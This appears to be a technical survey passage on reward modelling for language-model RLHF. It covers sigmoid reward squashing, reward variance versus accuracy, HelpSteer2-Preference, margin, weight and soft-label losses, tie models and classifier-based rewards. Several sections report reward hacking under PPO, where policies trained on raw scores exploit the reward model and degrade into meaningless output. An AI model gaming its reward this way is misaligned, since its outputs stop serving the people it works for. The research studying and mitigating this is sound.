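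The argument for levelling off is that high scores are less trustworthy. In their experiments, the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's answers over reference answers tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, above which higher predictions did not reliably mean better answers.

Their formula passes the score gap through a sigmoid:

reward = (1/M) × Σ σ(r − r_ref(m)), summed over M reference answers

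The reference answers come from the policy before reinforcement learning. Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats one of them, so the average is a predicted win rate. The curve used as the link during fitting is now also the output function, applied to the difference between the new answer's score and a reference answer's score.

The slope of a transformation shows how much of a small improvement in the raw score reaches the policy.

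| Gap to the reference | Raw score | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Both transformations add almost no reward when an answer that is already far better than the reference improves further. When a very poor answer improves, the log-sigmoid raises the reward by nearly as much as the score rises, while the sigmoid hardly raises it.

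### Why the reference matters

Subtracting a reference score is called centring. It doesn't change the best policy when the raw scores are used, but it matters a great deal when a curved function is applied to them, because the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores determines where on the curve its answers fall.

Suppose ordinary answers to one prompt score about 0 and ordinary answers to another score about 4, only because comparisons never connected the two prompts. Without centring, improving an answer by one point raises the sigmoid reward by 0.23 on the first prompt and by 0.011 on the second. The same improvement would therefore add about twenty times as much reward on the first prompt. InstructGPT's adjustment would not fix this, because it subtracts the same constant on every prompt.

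Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt removes the unknown constant. It also starts training near the steepest part of the sigmoid, because the policy's initial answers are about as good as the reference answers. The gaps between their scores are therefore centred near zero, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.25, compared with 0.018 at a gap of 4.

Two sets of experiments support this. Wang and colleagues found that centring alone made no difference, as expected from the mathematics, and that the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than raw scores. Fu and colleagues tried several S-shaped functions, and the centred versions had consistently higher win rates than the uncentred ones. They normally used ten reference answers per prompt, but one worked about as well. A sigmoid centred on a single answer did much better than an uncentred one.

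### What the win rates show

For their main comparison, Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers, and then ran one pass of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm also used for InstructGPT. They used a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

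| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Raw score from a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 with a running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% |

Training on raw scores ruined the model, and its win rate was below the 50% that would mean no change. Asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it produced a meaningless string of impressive words. Clipping the scores also failed, possibly because the limits move with the running mean, so the upper limit rises as the policy finds higher-scoring answers.

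Linear rescaling to a fixed range reached 67.0%, so most of the improvement may come from the bound and only a few points from the sigmoid's curve. The curve may matter more in longer training. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with linear rescaling but stayed high with the centred sigmoid.

The table exaggerates the benefit of squashing because it compares models at the end of training, when the raw-score model had already collapsed. A developer who tracked the win rate would have stopped earlier, and the researchers say that squashing does little for the best model found during a run. Its main advantage is giving the developer more time to stop before quality falls.

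The comparison also changes the size of the reward along with its shape. A sigmoid shrinks every score difference to at most a quarter of its original size, which has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty at least four times as strong. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues increased the penalty tenfold without squashing, and the win rate improved. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models at equal distances from the reference policy, so their experiment is better evidence that the shape itself helps. This difference in design may also partly explain why their log-sigmoid did so much worse in the later study.

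Squashing the reward delays reward hacking but does not rule it out. The main comparison used a penalty of λ = 0.005. With that penalty, if training continued to the optimum, raising an answer's reward from 0.98 to 0.99 would still make the answer about seven times as likely, since e^(0.01/0.005) is 7.4. The flat part of the curve protects the policy mainly by slowing its progress toward that optimum.

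Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between raw and squashed rewards on four models with another public dataset. Under PPO, raw scores eventually led to reward hacking in three of them, and the win rate collapsed in two. The squashed reward prevented this. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, improved steadily with either reward. Two of the researchers judged 200 answer pairs from one of these runs and preferred the trained model's answers 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

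### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Squashing has a drawback, because a policy learns from differences between rewards. If all its answers to a prompt get about the same reward, making one more likely than another does little to raise the average reward.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers a policy would give to a prompt, so it depends on the policy as well as the reward model. It equals half the average squared score gap between two such answers, and multiplying every reward by c multiplies it by c².

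They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to any increase in quality, including quality measured by the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every answer correctly while giving them all nearly identical scores.

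A second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. Training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly, as long as that model gives one good answer a much higher score than all the rest.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the "true" reward and trained five others to imitate its preferences. They also made a perfectly accurate but low-variance reward by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they used each to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

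| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most varied of the five trained models | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Least varied of the five trained models | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because it comes from a handful of reward models that include the deliberately compressed one. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest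 correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

Accuracy matters more later in training. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward stopped improving sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy is also what matters in best-of-N sampling.

### What squashing does to the spread

The compressed reward in this experiment was an increasing transformation of the true reward, so a transformation can do harm even when it preserves the order of the scores. Whether it does depends on where it removes the spread between scores.

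For small differences between answers, a sigmoid multiplies the variance by the square of its slope. At a gap of 0, it divides the variance by 16. If all prompts start near this point, multiplying the rewards by 4 restores the original spread. At a gap of 4, the sigmoid divides the variance by about 3,200. Without centring, two prompts could differ 200-fold in reward variance only because of their arbitrary zero points, and no single multiplier would correct both.

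Centring prevents this at the start, but the spread still shrinks as the policy improves. Once its answers beat the references by a wide margin, they all score nearly 1 and learning slows. Razin and colleagues treat this as a defect, while Fu and colleagues want it as a safeguard. Both can be right because they address different stages of training. Early on, the scores are fairly reliable and a wide spread saves time. Later, when the policy's scores are too high to be reliable, slow learning limits the damage.

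The sigmoid also flattens the rewards for prompts on which the policy does much worse than the reference, where slow learning has no such benefit. Centring on the policy's own earlier answers makes this uncommon at first. If the reference were instead an answer the policy could rarely match, such as an expert's, most gaps would start on the lower flat part of the curve. A log-sigmoid would suit that case better, because it stays steep for poor answers.

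Some algorithms restore the spread of rewards automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group lie on a flat part of the sigmoid, this division scales their small differences back up to the usual size, which removes most of the sigmoid's dampening effect on the incentive to raise the score further.

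Fu and colleagues found that squashing helped less with GRPO, which they attribute to GRPO having no critic and therefore no value estimates to stabilise. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may be another reason. When they trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate fell to about 52% with raw scores and to about 62% with squashed ones. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than squashed ones, with a win rate of 84% against 81%.

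## HelpSteer2-Preference: comparisons, ratings and strength of preference

InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published a dataset in which the same people rated answers one by one, compared them, and graded how strong each preference was. The dataset allowed the first matched test of regression, which predicts each answer's rating, against Bradley-Terry training, which predicts which of two answers wins.

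### The same answers, rated and compared

The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, started from about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Three to five annotators per prompt rated both answers for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-step scale. They then judged one answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call them equal, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences.

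The annotators often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.489, where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three were still far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement on the remaining 7,118 pairs was 0.878, but much of that rise follows automatically from selecting verdicts that agree. The filtering also removed most of the pairs in which annotators judged the two responses to be nearly equal.

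Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preference between them. But when the ratings were equal, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons contain some information that a five-point rating loses.

### Regression against Bradley-Terry

For one answer with score r, the regression loss is

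(r − rating)²

The ratings run from 0 to 4, which gives the scores a zero point and a scale. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. Because it depends only on this difference, it does not fix the zero point.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with each loss and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which then had 2,985 pairs. Two versions of the Bradley-Terry loss also used the strength of each preference, one as a margin and the other as a weight.

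| Training | From scratch | After regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry with weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the best Bradley-Terry version are effectively tied. With this many pairs, a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point, and the researchers picked the version of each model that scored highest on RewardBench, the same benchmark used to compare them. Christiano and colleagues had found that regression did much worse on robot tasks, but their targets were total rewards that varied widely in size, while these ratings had only five values.

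The best method trained the network first on the ratings and then on the weighted comparisons, which gave a score of 93.7. Moving the network's parameters further in the direction that the second stage had moved them raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

To find out whether the comparisons added information or just more training, the researchers repeated the second stage with pairs derived from the ratings. The score was 92.9, no better than regression alone, so the direct comparisons probably did add information. How much they added is uncertain, because removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench's, less than 1% of the data, lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3, eliminating more than half of the gain over regression.

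A developer can also use regression scores to discard answers below a chosen threshold, because a score of 4 means a perfectly helpful answer. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores are useful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. They ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues note that an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

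### How the benchmarks have moved

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturation and biased towards models trained on GPT-4's preferences, so a score of 94 is now weak evidence of a model's quality. Wang and colleagues had already seen signs of this bias. Their best model was within about 2 points of a leading rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on difficult chat pairs labelled by people, but 11 to 19 points behind it on pairs labelled by GPT-4.

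High scores on RewardBench also don't reliably translate into high scores on other test sets. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) collects results in which the same Skywork model scores 93.8 on RewardBench but averages 57.8 on three other test sets, while GPT-4o scores 86.7 on RewardBench and averages 66.2 on the other three.

The successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 cases. Most of them compare one good answer with three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50% (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). RewardBench 2 is also approaching saturation, according to *IF-RewardBench* (2026).

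Papers on newer benchmarks therefore also try to show that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, compared rankings on the benchmark with rankings after best-of-N sampling and after PPO, and found rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37. The correlations for two alternative benchmarks were 0.03 to 0.14. Even the highest of these correlations is weak, so a one-point gain on any such benchmark is poor evidence that a loss function is better.

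### Margin, weight and soft label

There are three common ways to train a reward model to distinguish a "much better" answer from a "slightly better" one. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, subtracts a margin inside the logistic function. Wang and colleagues multiply the loss by a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The third way is to use a soft label, which replaces the target of 1 with a probability, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better".

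The last column below shows the size of each loss's gradient when the model already scores the preferred answer 1 higher than the other. A larger gradient pushes more strongly to widen that gap.

| Method | Loss | Value at a gap of 1 | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(d) | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 1 | −log σ(d − 1) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Weight of 3 | −3 log σ(d) | 0.94 | 0.81 |
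| Soft label of 0.75 | −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d) | 0.56 | 0.02 |

A margin changes the gap that training pushes the model toward. With a margin of 1, the gap has to reach 2 before the loss falls to 0.31, which the plain loss reaches at a gap of 1. A weight changes only how much the pair counts relative to other pairs. If judges split 80 to 20 on a pair, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39. Multiplying every judgment on that pair by 3 triples the loss at every gap, so the lowest point stays at 1.39. Giving every judgment a margin of 1 instead moves the lowest point to 2.15.

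This holds only if all judgments on a pair have the same weight. If the 80 judgments are "much better" and the 20 are "slightly better", weights of 3 and 1 act like extra votes, so the split becomes 240 to 20 and the best gap rises to 2.48.

A soft label gives the reward gap a finite target. The loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest at a gap of 1.10, which is why its gradient is small at a gap of 1. Above 1.10, the gradient reduces the gap. Using soft labels is equivalent to label smoothing with a different error rate for each strength of preference. Margins and weights don't set an upper limit, so the gap can still grow indefinitely if the judges all agree.

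Wang and colleagues prefer weights to margins partly because a margin can produce a large loss on a correct prediction, which they worry could drive the model away from that prediction. For a "much better" pair with a gap of 1, a margin of 3 gives a loss of 2.13, against 0.94 for a weight of 3. But training follows the gradient, and the two gradients here are similar (0.88 and 0.81) and both widen the gap. The gradients differ more when the model strongly disagrees with the label. At a gap of −3, the weighted loss has a gradient almost three times as large as the margin loss, so a mistaken "much better" label would do more damage with weights. Wang and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare, because annotators are more likely to mislabel close pairs.

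### What strength labels have added

Margins improve accuracy only slightly. Llama 2's annotators used four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", and Meta's researchers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these grades, then margins one third as large. Accuracy on their helpfulness test was 62.5% without margins, 63.0% with the small ones and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but didn't help on the closest pairs.

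Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, with fewer in between. This could matter more than a half-point difference in accuracy, because reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of the scores. Meta standardised the scores before reinforcement learning, but that corrects only their overall spread, not the split into two groups.

Meta later removed the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it brought diminishing improvements once the dataset had grown. Lambert reports that using preference strength has not become standard and that most developers reduce each comparison to a chosen and a rejected answer.

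Weights did better than margins in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, but the advantage was not clear in the final chat models. Wang and colleagues trained models with the plain, margin and weighted versions of DPO, which scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Each score was uncertain by almost 3 points either way.

### What a soft label assumes

People usually choose the numbers in soft labels by intuition. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead defines "slightly better" as "75% of people would prefer this answer" and suggests including this definition in the instructions for annotators. The method's one assumption is that the labels for a pair average to the true share of people who prefer the first answer. For example, a true share of 80% is consistent with 60% of annotators answering "better" (1) and 40%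 answering "same" (0.5).

Under this assumption, soft labels and yes-or-no labels lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but soft labels are less noisy when data is limited. Liu and colleagues prove that a finer scale never increases the model's capacity to fit random noise, and in their experiments finer scales gave higher accuracy. Replacing some ordinary pairs with ties also helped, with the total number of pairs held constant.

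Strength of preference is different from agreement among annotators. Under HelpSteer2-Preference's guidelines, annotators should prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Annotators who follow this rule would all call the shorter answer "slightly better", so the true share preferring it would be 100%, not 75%. Strength and agreement do tend to go together, though. Llama 2's annotators agreed more often on pairs with a clear difference.

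### Ties

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties. Christiano and colleagues split the label for a tie equally between the two options, but statisticians had already developed two ways to add ties to the model itself.

The first dates from 1967 and is due to Rao and Kupper. *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (2024) sets it out in terms of the strengths w:

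P(A wins) = w(A) / (w(A) + θ w(B)), with θ ≥ 1

P(B wins) has the same form, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When θ is 1, ties have zero probability and the model is Bradley-Terry again. In terms of scores, the formula becomes σ(d − log θ), which is the probability in Llama 2's loss with a margin of log θ. Using the same margin on every pair is therefore equivalent to assuming that judges can declare ties, then training only on the pairs they did not tie.

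The other model is Davidson's, from 1970, which makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(tie) = ν√(w(A)w(B)) / (w(A) + w(B) + ν√(w(A)w(B)))

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to stay equal to the ratio of strengths, which the Rao-Kupper model does not guarantee. The table compares the models when answer A is four times as strong as answer B, with tie parameters set so that two equally strong answers would tie a third of the time.

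| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 80% | – | 20% | 4 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 67% | 22% | 11% | 6 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 4 |

The difference matters when researchers discard ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Fitting plain Bradley-Terry to the remaining pairs still gives the correct gap of 1.39 if judges follow Davidson's model, but overestimates it as 1.79 if they follow Rao and Kupper's.

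Half-and-half labels are closer to Davidson's model because, when ties are rare, the two losses for a tied pair differ only by a constant. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fit its data significantly worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side.

### Learning the thresholds

The Rao-Kupper model has one threshold on each side of zero. Judges declare a tie when the gap they perceive, which includes random error, falls between the two. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, add a threshold for every grade of preference and learn them all from the data:

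P(verdict for A of grade k or stronger) = σ(d − ζₖ)

Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the thresholds for B are the negatives of these. At a gap of 1, the model assigns a probability of 24% to "slightly better", 26% to "better", 12% to "much better", 20% to a tie, and 18% to some preference for B.

Under this model, the loss for a "slightly better" label rises if the gap is too large or too small. The scores can still grow without bound because the thresholds can grow with them. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap falls between the right thresholds, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss. They therefore add a squared penalty on the thresholds.

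They compared this method with the three simpler ones on three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. Averaging their results over the six combinations gives these scores:

| Use of strength | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 74 | 60 |
| Margin | 75 | 63 |
| Weight | 77 | 62 |
| Learned symmetric thresholds | 78 | 64 |

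Learned thresholds had the highest average on both benchmarks, but they came first in only seven of the twelve tests. With the language model Mistral-7B, weights beat thresholds on RewardBench for both datasets. Weights beat margins on one benchmark and lost to them on the other, so the ranking that Wang and colleagues found may not hold generally.

The thresholds do let the model predict how strong a preference is. On held-out pairs, it predicted the correct one of seven levels 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When thresholds were added to an already trained reward model, it was exactly right at most 16.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

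Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranks a pair wrongly, the two scores differ by only 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for plain Bradley-Terry, and they conclude that its errors are much less severe. But the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the model's scores small, which automatically shrinks these gaps. Comparing severity would require putting both models' scores on a common scale. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on scale.

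### Margins without a grading scale

Two methods from 2025 set a different margin for each pair without asking annotators for grades. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

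L = −log σ([s(A) − s(B)] − [s(C) − s(D)])

Training treats the second bracket as a constant, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing its preference between C and D. The researchers apply the idea to DPO, where they also cap the margin because training was unstable without a cap.

The researchers tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using strength labels derived from an existing dataset's scores. One version used every preference equally often. It classified about 8 percentage points more test pairs correctly than the nearest alternative, even though one alternative had direct access to the scores. Another version drew pairs at random, and so trained more on strong preferences. It was less accurate but produced better answers. When a language model supplied the strength labels, the researchers tested only the random version, which improved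 the answers but not the accuracy.

The other method, described by Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, takes the margin from the reward model's own ability to write text. Its target is role-playing chatbots, for which expert labels are expensive. The margin is

M = (text loss on the rejected answer) − (text loss on the preferred answer)

The text loss is low when the model assigns an answer a high probability. If the model gives the preferred answer a much higher probability than the rejected one, the margin is large and training requires a wide gap between them. If the rejected answer is more probable, the margin is negative and training requires less. This protects against wrong labels, but it also slows the correction of the model's own mistaken preferences.

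Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over plain Bradley-Terry at ranking role-play answers. Besides using the margin, their method keeps training the model to write text and adds new pairs from a pool of 20,000 unlabelled examples, so the margin accounts for only part of the gain.

### A distribution over grades

All these methods still give each answer one number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that instead outputs a probability for every grade on a fixed scale. It needs no added scalar layer, because the language model's ordinary vocabulary layer supplies the probabilities of the grades. The preference formula treats the two answers' grades as independent draws:

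P(A preferred) = Σ P(A has grade s) × P(B has a grade below s), summed over grades s

Take a scale with only three grades:

| Answer | Bad | Normal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 20% |

A gets the higher grade with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57. B gets the higher grade with probability 0.13, and the grades are equal with probability 0.30.

Bradley-Terry is a special case of the continuous version, obtained when each answer's quality follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. If the shape can vary, a distribution with two peaks can represent annotators who disagree about an answer. The model can also have a bounded scale without a cap on its predictions, because it can predict a preference with near-certainty by making both distributions narrow. A tanh output caps predictions because the assumed noise stays the same size.

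But the spread of the distribution is not necessarily a good measure of uncertainty. The training loss penalizes equal grades, so training keeps moving preferred answers towards the top grade and rejected ones towards the bottom. With consistent labels, a mediocre answer that always beats worse ones would end up at the top. Region flooding tuning addresses this by using additional labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to keep each answer's probability within the matching part of the scale. These labels also give the scores the same meaning across prompts.

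The measured gains do not isolate the effect of the new output. Without the quality labels, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5 on three test sets, against 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. The two started from different language models, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored higher only on RMB (75.6 against 57.9) and lower on the other two test sets. Adding the quality labels raised the three-test average by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size.

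## Sun, Shen and Ton: is the right order enough?

The strength labels in HelpSteer2-Preference were meant to help reward models learn how much better one answer is than another. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that a reward model used to pick out good answers may not need this information, because it only has to rank the answers correctly.

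Sun, Shen and Ton begin with a puzzle about the Bradley-Terry model, which suits tournaments, where every player has many matches. Estimating a separate score for each of N players from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, or roughly 900,000 for 80,000 answers. A reward-modelling dataset with that many answers typically has only 40,000 comparisons, and the model must later score new answers too.

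### Logistic regression on embeddings

Sports analysts face a similar problem when a new team joins a league, but they can still predict its results from features such as its players and funding. In 1973, A. Springall extended Bradley-Terry this way by writing each score as a weighted sum of features.

For text, the features can come from an embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and its answer. If e is the embedding and w is a list of learned weights, then

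P(A preferred) = σ(w·e(A) − w·e(B)) = σ(w·(e(A) − e(B)))

This is ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between two embeddings as its input. There is now one unknown per embedding dimension instead of one per answer. With 2,048 weights, 40,000 comparisons are about 20 per weight.

Sun and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a small neural network that scores each embedding separately. The same network scores both answers, so swapping them reverses the sign of the difference between their scores. The network can also score a new answer without comparing it to another.

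### What the convergence theorem proves

Sun and colleagues prove that the network's predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−a), with

a = (1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d)

Here d is the length of the embedding, β measures how smoothly the true reward varies with the embedding, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare lopsided pairs are. The error is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one, with the logarithm capped so that a single overconfident prediction can't make the error infinite.

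The theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed embedding. The network must be sparse, with bounded weights and a size that grows with the data, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. But developers usually fine-tune the whole language model, which changes the embedding, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the standard method.

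The guaranteed rate is also extremely slow for long embeddings. With d = 2,048, β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent a is about 0.002, and halving the bound takes around 10^154 times as many comparisons. The theorem shows that the method eventually approaches the right answer, but not that 40,000 comparisons are enough. Real rewards probably depend on far fewer than 2,048 independent features, which would make learning much faster than the bound suggests.

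Accurate probabilities don't always give accurate score gaps. Raising a predicted preference from 50% to 51% widens the gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% widens it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

If the goal is only to choose the best answer, clear preferences are more useful. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study the true reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest learned score instead of the best one. They prove that the average loss is at most proportional to

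(mean squared error of the scores)^(1/(3 − 2c))

where c rises from 0 towards 1 as the best answer becomes a clearer winner on most prompts. If the squared error falls a thousandfold, this bound falls tenfold when c is 0 and almost a thousandfold when c is near 1. When the best answer is far ahead of the others, small errors in the scores don't change which answer comes first.

### Order consistency

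A learned reward is order-consistent if it ranks every two items as the true reward does:

(learned score of A − learned score of B) × (true reward of A − true reward of B) > 0

This is the same as requiring the learned score to be a strictly increasing function of the true reward. The two answers may belong to different prompts.

Order consistency is a much weaker assumption about the judges than Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues assume only that a judge is right at least half the time, and more often when the difference in true reward is larger. The logistic and probit links both satisfy this, as do many others. If the judge is right more than half the time on every pair, then with unlimited data the ranking that agrees with the most labels is the true one. A developer can therefore train a reward model to agree with as many labels as possible without knowing the link.

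The paper's formal guarantee is much weaker than this argument. In one case it covers, if the reward model agrees with 99.75% of the labels on new pairs and the judge is right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs, the model is guaranteed to rank just under 75% of pairs correctly. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so no model could match 99.75% of labels like theirs.

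### Predicting whether an answer won

If order is enough, an ordinary classifier can replace Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, the preferred answer labeled "won" and the other labeled "lost". The classifier learns to predict the label from one answer's embedding, and its log-odds of "won" serve as the reward. If it classifies both answers in a pair correctly, it also ranks them correctly.

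The classifier takes one answer at a time as input, so the developer can use any standard classification method, including decision trees. Bradley-Terry needs a model that scores two answers and is trained on the difference between their scores.

The classifier's score reflects an answer's chance of beating a random opponent. Suppose answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, judges follow Bradley-Terry, and each opponent is equally likely to have any of these rewards.

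| True reward | Chance of winning | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | −0.98 |
| 1 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.25 |

The scores put the answers in the right order, but the gaps shrink from 1 and 2 to 0.78 and 1.45. Sun and colleagues prove that the score is never lower than the true reward minus a constant. That bound alone would not preserve the order. The order is preserved because a better answer is more likely to win when compared with the same set of answers.

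If both answers in each pair come from the same prompt, each answer is compared only with other answers to that prompt. The classifier can still rank the answers to one prompt correctly, but an excellent answer wins only half the time if every answer to its prompt is excellent. It can then score lower than a mediocre answer to a prompt whose other answers are terrible.

The classifier also discards information, because an answer gets the same label whether it loses to an excellent answer or a terrible one. With accurate labels, Bradley-Terry should therefore learn more from each comparison.

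### More than 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues compared three reward models: a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier with the same type of network, and a classifier built from decision trees with LightGBM. The answers came from six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers from GPT-4. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets.

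The researchers used an existing reward model as the judge. They had it choose the better answer with probability σ(β × difference in reward) and varied β from 0.5 to 10, which produced error rates from 38% down to 5%. They also varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and the way they paired answers, and ran each setting with five random seeds.

They tested each reward model with best-of-N sampling. For every test prompt, the reward model chose one of 500 answers, and the judge's own error-free score measured how good that answer was. They chose this test partly because reinforcement learning would have required training a separate language model for each of the 12,000 settings. With best-of-N, each run took less than half an hour on one processor core.

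In the main comparison, with 40,000 comparisons and β = 1, the classifiers generally chose better answers than Bradley-Terry. They also did better with fewer comparisons, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. But Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, which fits the idea that classifiers discard useful information.

The result for smaller datasets comes from tests with β = 1, one of the noisier settings. Human labels are often noisy enough to favour the classifiers. But Sun, Shen and Ton used one untuned configuration for each method, so a Bradley-Terry network with stronger protection against overfitting might have matched the classifiers.

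With so many runs, the general pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The runs are weaker evidence that the pattern holds elsewhere, because they all used embeddings from Gemma 2B and a reward model as the judge. The simulated errors also became rarer as the difference in reward grew, so they don't represent careless mistakes on easy pairs.

More comparisons bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the true reward gained through best-of-N sampling rises linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons adds about as much reward as going from 40,000 to 400,000.

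### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, but neither Bradley-Terry nor the classifier requires this. Sun and colleagues also paired random answers from different prompts, and reward models trained on these pairs chose better answers in best-of-N sampling.

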